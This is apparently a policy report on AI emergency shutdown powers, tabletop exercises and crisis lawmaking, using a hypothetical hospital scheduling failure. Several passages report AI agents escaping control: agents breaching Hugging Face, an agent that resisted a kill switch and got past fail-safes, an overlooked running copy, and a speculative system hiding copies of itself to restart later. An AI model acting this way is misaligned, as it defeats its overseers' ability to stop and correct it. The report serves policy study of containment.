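| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Imminent danger of over 50 deaths or severe injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from listed causes | A model's release or deployment | Private draft |
| CLTR | British ministers | An AI emergency | Public access to a model | Think-tank report |

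### Shutting down the hospital agents

In the invented hospital case, two governors wanted the model shut off after 24 hours, but the developer offered to roll it back only for the hospital vendors. Suppose H.R. 9917 had been in force and the model had met both coverage tests.

The clearest trigger is unintended conduct that causes ten deaths or $100 million in damage. Unlike California's SB 53, this covers an ordinary bad update, because any cause qualifies as long as nobody intended the result. But on Tuesday night nobody has counted the deaths, and doctors will need months to do so. The damage might be easier to establish. Across 140 hospitals, $100 million is about $714,000 each, which a large hospital could plausibly lose in a week without scheduled operations. Somebody would still have to collect the figures, and the bill does not specify whether lost income counts as damage.

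DHS could order a shutdown sooner by treating the incident as a loss of control. The bill's examples include a system that behaves contrary to its operator's instructions "in a context relating to critical infrastructure", and the US government classes health care as critical infrastructure. The agents were told to book operations and are cancelling them. The developer could answer that the agents are pursuing the right goal badly and have no unintended goal. DHS would probably prevail in the short term, since its order would stay in force during an appeal.

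The secretary of homeland security would issue the order. This would settle part of the dispute about who is in charge, because one named official would decide about the model even if the health department ran the medical response. The secretary would have to consult Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who also chairs the Super Intelligence Force.

The bill sets no minimum waiting time, so an order could go out on Tuesday night if CISA already understood the problem. But CISA might not, because a developer has 15 days to report a covered incident, and the hospitals would be running again by then. CISA would have to learn of the problem from the hospitals or the state health departments.

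If the developer petitioned at the Thursday night deadline, DHS would have until the following Tuesday to reply, and the outage would be over by then. In practice, only the first decision would matter, and it would be based on what CISA knew after one day.

A sensible order would suspend the four vendors' accounts, or move them to the earlier version of the model, and leave everyone else alone. But the developer has already offered a rollback and the hospitals can turn the agents off themselves, so an order would add little unless the developer withdrew that offer or its engineers were wrong about the cause.

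A full shutdown would be worse because the pharmacies and ambulance dispatchers would lose a system that was still working for them, and the hospitals' schedules would still be damaged. The bill does little to prevent this mistake. DHS must consider the risk to critical infrastructure when it writes the general rules on shutdown capability, but when it gives an order, the only explicit test is whether the action is proportionate to the incident. That test does not mention the harm the shutdown itself would do.

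California's plan might work faster, since an order would take immediate effect. Most people would consider closed operating theatres in a large part of the state an emergency. But the affected hospitals are in five states, and a vendor may serve several of them through one account. If the developer could not separate California's hospitals from the rest, the governor's order might force it to cut off the hospitals in all five states, as Anthropic cut off all of Fable 5's users.

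The other proposals give different results. Anthropic's draft would probably not allow an order, because a bad update is not on its list of causes. Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary would have to find that a week of failed scheduling is an imminent catastrophic risk to issue one, which is doubtful.

### What an order cannot reach

A shutdown order works best on a model that runs on its developer's own servers. If the developer has published the weights, anyone who has downloaded them can keep running the model, and nobody can recall the copies. H.R. 9917 mostly leaves this problem to later updates of its definitions, when DHS would have to consider how companies make weights available. The bill covers companies that offer a system through a hosted service or something similar, so a company that only publishes weights may not be covered. An order might reach a large cloud company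 that sells access to an open model, but not the thousands of smaller users. It also would not reach the adaptive computer worm that University of Toronto researchers built from freely available models.

A shutdown order is also harder to enforce when the developer or the system is abroad. H.R. 9917 lets DHS investigate abroad where other law allows, but a foreign developer with no American business could ignore the fines. Britain has the same problem with most of the leading models. A minister with CLTR's proposed powers could restrict access to a system for people in Britain, but it could keep running in the United States and attack British networks from there.

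The developer may also be unable to stop the system. Tom's Hardware reports that one OpenAI agent failed to respond to a kill switch and got past several fail-safes before staff stopped it manually. This is a good reason to require companies to maintain and test a shutdown capability, whether or not officials should have the power to use it. According to Roll Call, Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a group that supports H.R. 9917, said no current law guarantees that the largest developers can turn their systems off.

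Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute is sceptical of the whole approach. He told Reason (*'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, 2026) that the government was "very unlikely" to be able to use such a law immediately against a cyber intrusion. He also expects companies to do only the legal minimum, which would create "a sort of false baseline of safety".

The Hugging Face attack supports the point about speed, because it ended before anyone knew which company to send an order to. Thierer's argument is weaker for slower failures, such as a week of broken hospital scheduling, or for a system that keeps causing harm after investigators have identified it. The false baseline is a real risk, but it is hard to see how a requirement would make companies prepare less for a shutdown than they do without one.

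Many services now depend on a few models, and this may limit governments more than any gap in the law. Bureau of AI advises companies to document how each important system can be disabled, how long that takes and what breaks downstream, and then to rehearse the shutdown. An official who had that information for the hospital developer's model would know that the pharmacies would be affected before signing a shutdown order. H.R. 9917 asks DHS to consider requiring a way to move services to a backup or an earlier version, but it would not require a hospital to keep staff who can schedule operations on paper.

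### The case against emergency powers

Cato accepts that a governor might one day need emergency powers against AI, but it worries that officials will invoke them before an emergency begins and keep them after it ends. Experience with Covid-19 supports this concern. Michigan's supreme court struck down a 1945 law that had let the governor extend emergency declarations indefinitely. Pennsylvania's voters limited declarations to 21 days unless legislators extend them, and Kentucky and Ohio also adopted limits. These changes all came after governors had used the powers, when people's views of the rules depended partly on their views of the governor.

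The economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt compared countries in *Emergencies: On the Misuse of Government Powers* (2022) and found that natural disasters of the same severity kill more people where the constitution gives the executive more advantages in an emergency. They thought the most plausible explanation was that governments use disasters as a pretext to gain power. They also found that human rights suffer more where it is easier to declare a state of emergency.

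These findings are correlations, and a state of emergency is a far larger power than an order to suspend one company's product. Still, they are evidence against the assumption that more emergency power saves more lives. They also suggest that it matters how easily a power can be invoked, and H.R. 9917 is weak on this point. AI systems often fail to follow instructions, and the bill's definition of loss of control includes any system that acts against instructions in a "high-stakes context", a phrase the bill does not define.

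Cato proposes that emergency declarations require objective findings, preferably from a technical body independent of the company involved, and lapse unless the legislature approves them within a short period, such as 14 days. Each renewal would need a new vote and new evidence. The law would also specify which emergency powers apply to AI and exclude the most sweeping ones, such as commandeering property.

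H.R. 9917 meets some of these conditions. Its powers are specific to AI, it lists the triggers, and a developer can go to court. But the secretary who gives the order also decides whether an incident has occurred, after consulting only other members of the administration. The bill requires a report to Congress but sets no deadline for it, and it does not require congressional approval. It also sets no end date for an order. Britain's Civil Contingencies Act is more than 20 years old and much broader, but it has stronger time limits. Emergency regulations lapse after 30 days, or within seven days of reaching Parliament unless both houses approve them.

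Anthropic's draft would add the strongest check by requiring a judge's approval before any order. Judges can act within hours when they have to, but officials in the hospital case would have little evidence to show a judge on the first night. A better compromise would let an order based on incomplete information take effect at once, but expire after a few days unless a judge confirmed it.

Such a compromise would still leave out the model's users, because under H.R. 9917 only the developer can petition DHS or seek court review. A pharmacy chain that lost its system in a full shutdown could not appeal under the bill, and the developer might prefer not to fight the government on its behalf. The bill also has no test for when a suspended system may restart, so DHS could leave an order in place because nobody wanted to take responsibility for lifting it.

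These safeguards also do not cover informal pressure, such as the instructions that Clayton said officials gave Anthropic in October. A developer that could face an order costing it $20 million a day has good reason to agree to a telephone request, which no court would review.

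## Would the plans work under pressure?

Parts of the plans would probably work, mainly in emergencies slow enough for officials to meet and talk. No government has used an AI response plan in a mid-scale disaster, so the evidence comes from exercises, expert analysis and other kinds of emergency, above all Covid-19. In the exercises, players could usually name sensible protective steps, but they struggled to work out who was responsible, what they could switch off, and when an incident had become a crisis.

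### Four meetings about a robot insurgency

The most detailed published exercise on an AI emergency comes from RAND, an American research organisation. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes four runs of the same invented crisis over two months, starting in spring 2025. The players acted as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president. Each run lasted two hours and required no preparation from the players.

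Fifty people took part, in groups of 11 to 14. Seventeen were current or former government officials, seven of them senior enough to count as principals, and the other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. The fourth group consisted entirely of officials, while nine of the 12 people in the third were junior analysts.

In the first turn, a cyberattack has hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States. Twenty-six people are dead in Los Angeles, other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is behind them. A week later, in the second turn, the players learn that the attackers are AI agents outside anyone's control. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and begun to take over factories. They do not communicate, and their motives are unknown.

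All four groups discussed who was to blame, because the answer changed what they wanted to do. If China was responsible, players saw an act of war and wanted to head off Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, players wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they needed China's help quickly to lock down networks. A president would find it hard to mobilise against China while asking for its cooperation.

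The groups also looked for steps worth taking regardless of who was responsible. They suggested strengthening cyberdefences around critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots and vehicles. Because they were uncertain about further attacks, they leaned towards more aggressive measures, even disruptive ones.

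Every group wanted to shut down the systems at risk but doubted that the government could. Players did not know which systems were most vulnerable or how to take them offline safely, so they fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's list of critical infrastructure sectors. They could not estimate how their emergency measures would affect the economy. In the two groups that discussed the public's role, some players thought civilians might help by destroying dangerous machines, while others feared that vigilantes would wreck equipment the response needed. In the second turn, all four groups wanted to attack the agents but were unsure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating one data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons.

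RAND's main result is a list of what the players wished they had. Their priorities were a way to analyse AI models and attacks quickly, probably with the developers' help; backups for critical infrastructure; and a detailed plan for finding, tracking and shutting down compromised systems. RAND did not publish a tally of what each group finally advised the president.

Four runs can show which problems different groups run into, but not how often a government would succeed. RAND's design also produced some of these problems. It withheld the attacker's identity in the first turn, so unsurprisingly every group wanted better attribution. The players also thought the possible responses were incompatible, which is more informative because it means a wrong guess would have serious consequences. The exercise doesn't show that the capabilities on the list would have helped. RAND has suggested testing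 this in future runs, for example by giving players a way to identify the attacker quickly.

Some of the most likely failures also could not happen in this exercise format. The players sat together with a facilitator and their staff brought them options, so they could not overlook a warning email, as Services Australia did for a day and a half. In addition, only one of the four groups pointed out that a rogue AI would probably have compromised the telecommunications the groups planned to use.

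### Other rehearsals

RAND's European arm, Britain's AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, developed a similar exercise for senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports that 15 to 20 officials in each country played cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using a model called FlowGPT for large-scale cyberattacks, and the players' own government had publicly backed and funded its developer. In the second turn, another developer released the weights of an equally capable model with few safeguards, and the government lost what leverage it had.

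The officials spent time debating whether they faced a national crisis or a routine problem, because nobody had agreed on a threshold beforehand. They also had no independent way to assess the model, so they relied on a risk assessment from the developer, which had reasons to play down the danger. Acting against the company would have meant admitting that the government had backed the wrong project. Countries investing in a national AI champion could face the same conflict, and a minister with the legal power to restrict a model may be unwilling to use it.

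These exercises are better evidence about governments than most of the Robot Insurgency runs, because all the players were senior officials. Some of their findings are also easy to act on. For example, the players found specific, practical information for the most exposed organisations more useful than broad public warnings or silence. In the hospital case, the government would tell the affected hospitals how to isolate the scheduling agents before it made a televised statement about AI.

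What a government needs depends on the kind of disaster. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises with 119 participants on the accidental release of an AI-generated virus. The participants' top priority was better biological surveillance and early warning. They disagreed about whether AI had fundamentally changed the biological threat, and about whether to restrict the models or concentrate on the people misusing them. A government preparing for this scenario would do well to spend much of its money on ordinary public health.

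RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* covers seven more games, in which China exploited American anger about AI and then attacked AI infrastructure. Players struggled to identify who was responsible quickly enough to respond. They also noted that state and local officials might face the campaign first, without clear communication with federal agencies. The hospital case also starts at the state level, with a phone call between two health officials.

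RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights On Artificial Intelligence Loss of Control Across Five Scenarios* draws on another 26 games, which brings the total for the four American series to 47. That is a respectable number, but nearly all the published evidence comes from one organisation and one method. More two-hour discussions will not show whether a night-shift engineer would answer the phone.

Government exercises have mostly been about cybersecurity. The first of CISA's two AI exercises in 2024 brought more than 50 experts to Microsoft's offices in Virginia for four hours in June, according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024). CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise* lists among its aims finding weaknesses in industry and government incident response plans, which is a better test of a plan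 than asking people what plan they would like.

In April 2026 the US Army held a half-day tabletop exercise at the Pentagon with 14 cybersecurity executives. *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense*, the Army's own account on EIN Presswire, describes a scenario in which an adversary uses AI to attack military networks faster than human defenders can respond. The Army wanted to find products it could adopt quickly, so the exercise provides little evidence of how civilian agencies would cope.

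Developers hold rehearsals too. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* cites an Axios report that Anthropic, OpenAI and others are working through scenarios in which a rogue AI damages finance, telecommunications, power or water. One topic is how to educate Congress after a major incident. It is sensible to prepare for that, but the public has no account of how the companies' engineers performed in the rehearsals.

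### Response and resilience

Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) identified the threshold problem in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND report published a year before the European exercises appeared. They found no clear point at which a loss of control should trigger an emergency response, and no consensus on the best warning signs. Two of the RAND researchers also worked on the European report, so the agreement is less independent than it looks. Somani and colleagues doubt that firewalls and malware detection would be enough, and they think containment may also fail if a system gains control of significant resources before anybody notices. They recommend that developers write escalation procedures and practise them regularly.

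Gruetzemacher describes in more detail what responders would do. His framework pairs response (containing the system, then removing the threat) with resilience (changing infrastructure and institutions beforehand so that fewer situations become hopeless and a shutdown does less harm). He sorts containment measures into three classes of severity, with different measures for accidents and for systems that resist.

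| Class | Effect on infrastructure | Measures for accidents | Measures for systems that resist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Minor, at most one data centre | Automatic kill switches, sealed environments, human checkpoints | Closer monitoring, isolating particular systems, defensive AI |
| 1 | Significant restrictions | Shutdowns ordered by regulators, dividing national networks, emergency limits on computing | Shutting down networks, denying computing power, an international response |
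| 2 | Widespread emergency shutdown | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries | Shutting down power and production despite catastrophic side effects |

Gruetzemacher designed these classes of measures for catastrophic losses of control, and the hospital case may fall below that threshold. If it did qualify, it would need only Class 0 measures, however serious the harm, because hospitals could turn off the agents and the developer could roll back the model without touching any networks or power supplies.

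The scale may also lack intermediate options. Gruetzemacher expects that an incident too large for one data centre would probably involve many coordinated agents or copies. If restricting a single site failed, responders might therefore have to restrict whole networks, which would do far more damage.

Gruetzemacher recommends automatic cut-offs for accidents, like those on stock exchanges and power grids. Those work because operators continuously measure something, such as share prices or grid frequency, and have agreed on a limit. AI agents in general have no equivalent measure, but individual users could set their own. For example, a hospital might automatically pause its scheduling agents if they cancelled more than a tenth of the next day's operations. Gruetzemacher also wants the cut-offs to disconnect the system if they themselves fail, which is safe only if the hospital can run without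 the agents for a while.

His argument for resilience is therefore the most useful part of the framework for mid-scale disasters. He reasons that leaders are more likely to authorise a shutdown if they expect its side effects to be manageable. In the hospital case, if the pharmacies and ambulance dispatchers had practised working without the model, a full shutdown would still have been excessive but much less harmful. Manual fallbacks would help just as much if the cause were an attack or a failure of the developer's servers.

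Removing the threat could be harder than containing it. Gruetzemacher imagines a system that hides copies of itself on consumer devices, with a program that monitors the news and restarts it once governments relax their restrictions. This scenario is speculative and assumes a very capable adversary, but responders could also overlook a copy that no adversary had hidden, as OpenAI did with a running copy of its model in July.

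In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) examines three options for responding to a catastrophic system that has already spread around the world. Nuclear explosions high above the Earth could disable electronics with electromagnetic pulses, but they could also cripple power supplies and lead other nuclear states to think they were under attack. Shutting down the internet would cut off essential services, and the shutdown would probably still be incomplete. Releasing specialised AI to compete with the rogue system or hunt it is speculative, and the new AI might itself escape control.

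Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable against such a system, which makes prevention and planning more important. His cases are much larger than mid-scale disasters, but they are relevant to how people behave in a crisis. Players in the Robot Insurgency exercise, which Vermeer helped to run, turned to electromagnetic pulse weapons during a two-hour meeting. It would be better to study the drawbacks of these weapons before a crisis.

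### What Covid-19 did to pandemic plans

The Global Health Security Index, which the Nuclear Threat Initiative and Johns Hopkins University published in October 2019, scored 195 countries on their readiness for epidemics. The United States came first and Britain second. The Covid-19 pandemic began within months, and both countries did poorly despite their high rankings.

Researchers disagree about whether the index had any predictive value. Haider and colleagues (2020), in *Epidemiology and Infection*, found no correlation between countries' scores and their detection speed or deaths. The COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators (2022), in *The Lancet*, compared 177 countries, adjusting for differences such as age, and found that preparedness scores did not explain infection rates or the share of infected people who died. Infection rates were lower in countries with less corruption and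 more trust in government and in other people.

Ledesma and colleagues (2023), in *BMJ Global Health*, found that countries with higher scores did better when measured by age-adjusted excess deaths, which include deaths that a country failed to attribute to the virus. Some of the researchers had worked on the index and so had an interest in the result, but the method is reasonable. High-scoring countries tend to be rich, with older people and better records, so raw death counts make them look worse than they were. Correcting for this probably explains much of the difference from the 2020 result. It explains less of the difference from the *Lancet* study, which also adjusted for age but examined infections and deaths per infection.

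Preparation seems to have helped on average, though a country could waste it. An index can record whether a country has laboratories and a plan, but it is much harder to score whether leaders will act on laboratory results or whether people will follow their advice. Comparisons of governments' readiness for AI emergencies measure similar things, so a high rank should offer little reassurance.

In October 2016 more than 900 people in Britain took part in Exercise Cygnus, a three-day simulation of an influenza pandemic. The report on the exercise concluded that the country's plans and capability were not sufficient for a severe pandemic, and local responders doubted that social care could take in the patients whom hospitals planned to discharge. In 2024 the public inquiry into Covid-19 found that officials had not finished carrying out most of the report's recommendations when the virus arrived,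 partly because the government had moved staff to planning for a no-deal Brexit. The inquiry also criticised Britain for preparing too much for influenza and too little for other diseases.

One product of that work, a draft emergency law, did prove useful and became a basis for the Coronavirus Act 2020. A small team can draft a law, but preparing thousands of care homes for a surge takes money, staff and years of attention from people who have other priorities, and much of that preparation was planned but not carried out. In the same way, governments could easily write plans for AI incidents and not act on them. Agencies have published guidance on AI incidents within months, but no government has yet made sure that each hospital can schedule operations by hand.

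### How an AI disaster would differ

Covid-19 gave governments weeks to react, though many wasted the time. An AI attack may be over before a committee can meet. The attack on Hugging Face, for example, took three days. Fast incidents call for measures that work without a meeting, such as automatic cut-offs and permission for local staff to disconnect an agent. Committee-based plans are better suited to slower disasters, such as a week of failed hospital scheduling, where officials still have many decisions to make after the first hour.

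In an AI emergency, the cause determines whether the government needs engineers, police or diplomats, and the evidence may be in a company's private logs. Attribution matters less in a pandemic, because doctors can treat patients without knowing where a virus came from. After Hugging Face disclosed its breach, OpenAI took four days to recognise that the agents involved were its own. A plan can reduce the harm from such delays by starting with steps that suit any cause. For example, hospitals should switch to paper and preserve their records whether they face a faulty update or an attack, while military options can wait until the cause is clearer.

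Plans for AI disasters also depend more on private companies than pandemic plans did, since health services already employed most of the doctors needed. Participants in the Robot Insurgency runs observed that the government would need information from whoever owned the affected networks. In a real emergency, every customer and several governments might call the same few engineers, who would also be trying to repair the model. Lawyers might tell some of those engineers to say little because they could be witnesses in a later lawsuit. A realistic exercise would include a developer that was slow, mistaken or unwilling to share its logs. The European scenario came close to this by making officials rely on a developer with a stake in the answer.

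Finally, Covid-19 left phones and the internet working, and officials ran much of the response by video call. An AI disaster could damage those tools, or leave people unsure whether a message was genuine. The simplest precaution is to decide beforehand what people should do if they lose contact. Gruetzemacher raises this for the most extreme shutdowns, where letting local operators act on their own would be very risky. Giving them that authority in advance is much easier to justify for small steps. For example, a hospital manager who can't reach the vendor should already have authority to turn off the AI agents and switch to paper.

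Officials could measure some of this directly. *Evaluating the Reliability of Emergency Response Systems for Large-Scale Incident Operations* (Jackson, Faith and Willis, 2010) used reports on real incidents to analyse how dependably response systems had performed. Few such reports exist for AI, but the incidents of 2026 provide some timings, including how long Services Australia took to open OpenAI's email and how long OpenAI took to find the last copy of its model. Officials could repeat both tasks in an unannounced drill and measure how long they now take.

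## Does a disaster open the way for new laws, and does it help to have them drafted?

A disaster can open the way for new laws, but often doesn't. A text drafted beforehand helps only if enough legislators already accept its main terms. The AI incidents of 2026 prompted a burst of bills in Congress. None of the main bills had become law by the start of December, although their sponsors had written several of them, at least partly, before the public heard about any attack.

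### When windows open

The standard account of policy windows comes from John Kingdon, an American political scientist who interviewed people working on federal health and transport policy for *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). Kingdon thought major change needs a problem, a proposal and favourable politics, and that these develop largely independently. People come to see some condition as a problem the government should fix. Specialists refine proposals, often for years and with no particular crisis in mind. Politics shifts with elections, the public mood and pressure from organised interests. A window opens when all three line up, and usually somebody with a favourite proposal takes advantage of it.

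On this account, a disaster can convince people that a risk they had tolerated is a problem, but it doesn't supply the workable proposal or the majority that a new law also needs. Policy windows can also open without a disaster, for instance after an election. Some open on a schedule, such as when a law is about to expire and legislators have to decide whether to renew it.

Thomas Birkland, another political scientist, calls an event a focusing event if it is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or reveals the possibility of greater harm, affects a particular place or group, and becomes known to officials and the public at about the same time. In *After Disaster* (1997) he compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and found that the effect of an event depended heavily on who was organised to use it. A community of scientists and engineers had recommendations to offer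 on earthquakes, but there was no real equivalent for hurricanes. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989 helped to end a long deadlock over liability, and Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act the next year.

Birkland's comparisons don't show how often focusing events change nothing, and that rate would be hard to calculate because people tend to forget such events. But some failures are well known. In December 2012 a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut. By April a bipartisan proposal to extend background checks on gun buyers had reached the Senate, where it got 54 of the 60 votes it needed. After thieves stole the data of about 147 million Americans from the credit bureau Equifax in 2017, Congress made credit freezes free but did not pass a general data security law. A limited change like the one after Equifax may be the more likely outcome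 for AI, since legislators can usually agree on a small fix that few people oppose.

### Chatham House's three crises

In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a Chatham House study, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) apply similar ideas to AI. They argue that rapid progress on international AI rules may be possible only after a crisis, and that governments should prepare for one. They examined three past crises through desk research and expert interviews.

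The financial crisis of 2007–08 led to the Dodd-Frank Act in the United States and stricter international standards on bank capital. Central banks and finance ministries already had the staff, powers and contacts to act. Every major economy was in trouble at once, and experts largely understood how the trouble spread. Poorer countries had little say in the new rules. Wilkinson and colleagues treat this as a warning to any government that might be absent from negotiations after an AI crisis.

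The WannaCry attack of May 2017 is the closest of the three to a mid-scale AI disaster. Within a day the ransomware infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries. It encrypted files at more than a third of the hospital and health trusts in Britain's National Health Service, forced hospitals to cancel appointments, and cost the service £92 million. An independent researcher stopped the spread that evening by buying a domain name. Companies and Britain's new National Cyber Security Centre coordinated much of the response through informal contacts. Britain later centralised its handling of cyber crises, but very little changed internationally because no institution had the jurisdiction or a prepared mechanism.

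Covid-19 was by far the deadliest of the three, but according to the study it left little or no durable international system for handling similar threats. Governments disputed where the virus came from, experts became political figures, and countries blamed each other and competed for vaccines.

From these cases Wilkinson and colleagues draw four factors that affect whether a crisis leads to effective rules:

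- **Framing.** People may see an isolated failure or a wider danger that justifies an exceptional response.
- **Legitimate authority.** Somebody must be able to decide quickly, and others must accept that person's right to do so.
- **Existing channels.** A crisis speeds up laws, forums and emergency procedures that already exist, and rarely creates them.
- **Aligned incentives.** Enough of the important players must gain from a reform to keep it in place once attention moves on.

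The factors are plausible and consistent with what Kingdon and Birkland say about the value of groundwork, but the evidence for them is thin. The researchers drew them from three famous crises, chosen for their variety, so the same crises can't be used to test the factors. They also can't show how often windows are missed. Measuring that would require listing every event above a certain size, including the forgotten ones, and counting the laws that followed. Even whether a single case succeeded depends on the outcome one looks for, since WannaCry was a success in London and close to a failure at the United Nations.

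### A crisis law made from old drafts

President George W. Bush signed the USA PATRIOT Act on 26 October 2001, 45 days after the attacks of 11 September. Officials moved that fast partly because they could draw on older proposals, including ones for surveillance powers that Congress had declined to grant in the 1990s. The Senate passed the final bill 98–1. Members of Congress complained afterwards that they had not had time to read it.

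Critics objected that the law weakened judicial control over searches and surveillance, and later events partly supported them. One section let the FBI obtain business records for terrorism investigations. The government later used it to collect the telephone records of millions of Americans, most of whom were not suspected of anything, and the public learned of this only through a leak in 2013. A federal appeals court ruled in 2015 that the section did not authorise the programme.

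Congress had set expiry dates for 16 provisions, and in 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. The business-records section kept its expiry date, which gave opponents of bulk collection some leverage. Congress ended the programme in 2015, the day after the section briefly lapsed.

Judged only by speed, the PATRIOT Act is a success for prepared drafting, but it also shows why such drafts should be published early. The objections to an old proposal still apply when it is revived, and in a crisis legislators may skip the scrutiny that had kept a bad provision out of law. Britain's Coronavirus Act 2020, which grew out of a draft law for an influenza pandemic, posed a milder version of this problem, because most members of Parliament had only days to consider powers that officials had been working on for years.

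### 2026 as a test

The Hugging Face attack met much of Birkland's definition. It was sudden and unusual, and although it did limited damage, it showed that worse was possible. Theo Bearman, a former British AI policy official, called it "a quintessential warning shot" in Common Dreams. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* reports that on the same day in August that a House subcommittee wrote to OpenAI, 15 Republican state attorneys general sent their own letter calling the incident "unprecedented and alarming". If a near miss could quickly produce a federal law, this one was a reasonable candidate.

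| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 14 May | Colorado's governor signed a weaker replacement for the state's 2024 AI Act |
| May | Connecticut's governor received, and later signed, a broad AI law, SB 5 |
| 4 June | Roll Call reported the draft Great American AI Act |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the breach |
| 21 July | OpenAI announced that its agents were responsible |
| 23 July | House members introduced H.R. 9917 (the AI Kill Switch Act) and H.R. 9925 (the FRONTIER Act) |
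| September | Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act |
| 3 November | Democrats won both houses of Congress |
| 19 November | Lori Trahan published a revised outline of the FRONTIER Act |
| 2 December | The United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law |

The FRONTIER Act is the clearest example of a text that existed before the attack. Its main sponsors, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, had released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act in June. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes the draft's most disputed feature, a three-year period in which federal law would override state laws on AI. A safety group also complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. According to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill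 introduced in House*, the FRONTIER Act supplied the legislative text for one part of that draft.

Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced H.R. 9917, which would let the government order a shutdown, only two days after OpenAI's announcement. Two days is little time to write a detailed bill, so they had probably started before the announcement. Lieu and Obernolte had also combined more than 20 earlier proposals in H.R. 8516. That package predates the attack, because the House numbers bills in order of introduction and its committees were already voting on bills with much higher numbers by June. PYMNTS (2026) called the package "something of a placeholder until the next Congress", because several committees would have to vote on different parts of it.

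The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act looks more like a response to the summer's events. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) explains that the Act would bar the release of superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until Congress sets up an agency to protect the public. One of the Act's criteria for superintelligence is the ability to get into secured systems without authorisation, which OpenAI's agents had just demonstrated.

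By 2 December Congress had enacted none of these. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reported that states were still acting in the absence of comprehensive federal legislation. The states' laws don't show that the attack made new laws easier to pass either. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), the industry asked for a veto in Connecticut on 7 May, when the bill had already passed. Colorado's new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements" from the 2024 Act, according to the privacy group EPIC, quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). California and New York had adopted their laws on frontier developers in 2025, before the attack.

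#### Why the drafts did not become law

Getting time on the House floor, which party leaders control, was a bigger obstacle for AI bills than drafting. In June a House committee approved an AI security bill 29 to 0, according to House Science Committee Republicans. But Saxena found in mid-September that 11 AI bills had cleared committee over the summer and none had reached the floor.

The FRONTIER Act also divided technology companies and state legislators over a central provision. Section 9(b) would stop states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about risk, outside audits and incident reporting. The companies want one national rulebook, while state legislators mostly don't want to give up their powers. In June, 203 legislators from 42 states had signed a letter against the three-year freeze in the earlier draft. Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican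 who signed it, said at a December panel that three years is a very long time in AI.

Trahan's revised outline of 19 November would let stricter state laws stand and override only the weaker ones. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him. The full text was still not public ten days after she published the outline.

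In Kingdon's terms, the attack gave Congress a problem, and Obernolte and Trahan had a proposal, but the political conditions for passing it were missing. The June draft saved the sponsors some writing but did not settle the balance between federal and state power, which they were still negotiating in November. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, published by Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, Democratic co-sponsor Scott Peters credits the early draft with producing a better bill. He may be right, because a public draft gave state legislators and safety groups something specific to object to before the vote.

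It is too early to say that the window has closed. Major laws often arrive long after the events that prompted them.

| Event | Law | Time between them |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks of 11 September 2001 | USA PATRIOT Act | 45 days |
| Launch of Sputnik, October 1957 | National Defense Education Act | 11 months |
| *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, March 1989 | Oil Pollution Act | 17 months |
| Collapse of Lehman Brothers, September 2008 | Dodd-Frank Act | 22 months |
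| OpenAI's announcement, 21 July 2026 | None by 2 December | 19 weeks so far |

(All the completed rows are events that did lead to a law, so they show how long success can take and nothing about how common it is.)

#### A different window

In November a spy scandal put more pressure on Congress than the agents had. According to Lau and colleagues, American officials had concluded that an executive linked to a major customer of the chipmaker Nvidia was a Chinese intelligence asset with close ties to Nvidia's chief executive. The scandal increased support for tighter controls on selling advanced AI chips to China. Members of Congress already had at least four bills on the subject, and they began revising the language to attach it to the annual defence bill. House leaders of both parties supported adding chip restrictions.

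This is what advocates of prepared bills hope for. The drafts existed, had supporters in both parties, and could be added to a larger bill that Congress passes every year. The language had not become law by the start of December, but it was further along than anything on incident reporting or shutdowns. Still, Congress can become more open to AI legislation without becoming more open to legislation on emergency response, and this language would do nothing for a hospital whose scheduling agents had failed.

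### What the November elections changed

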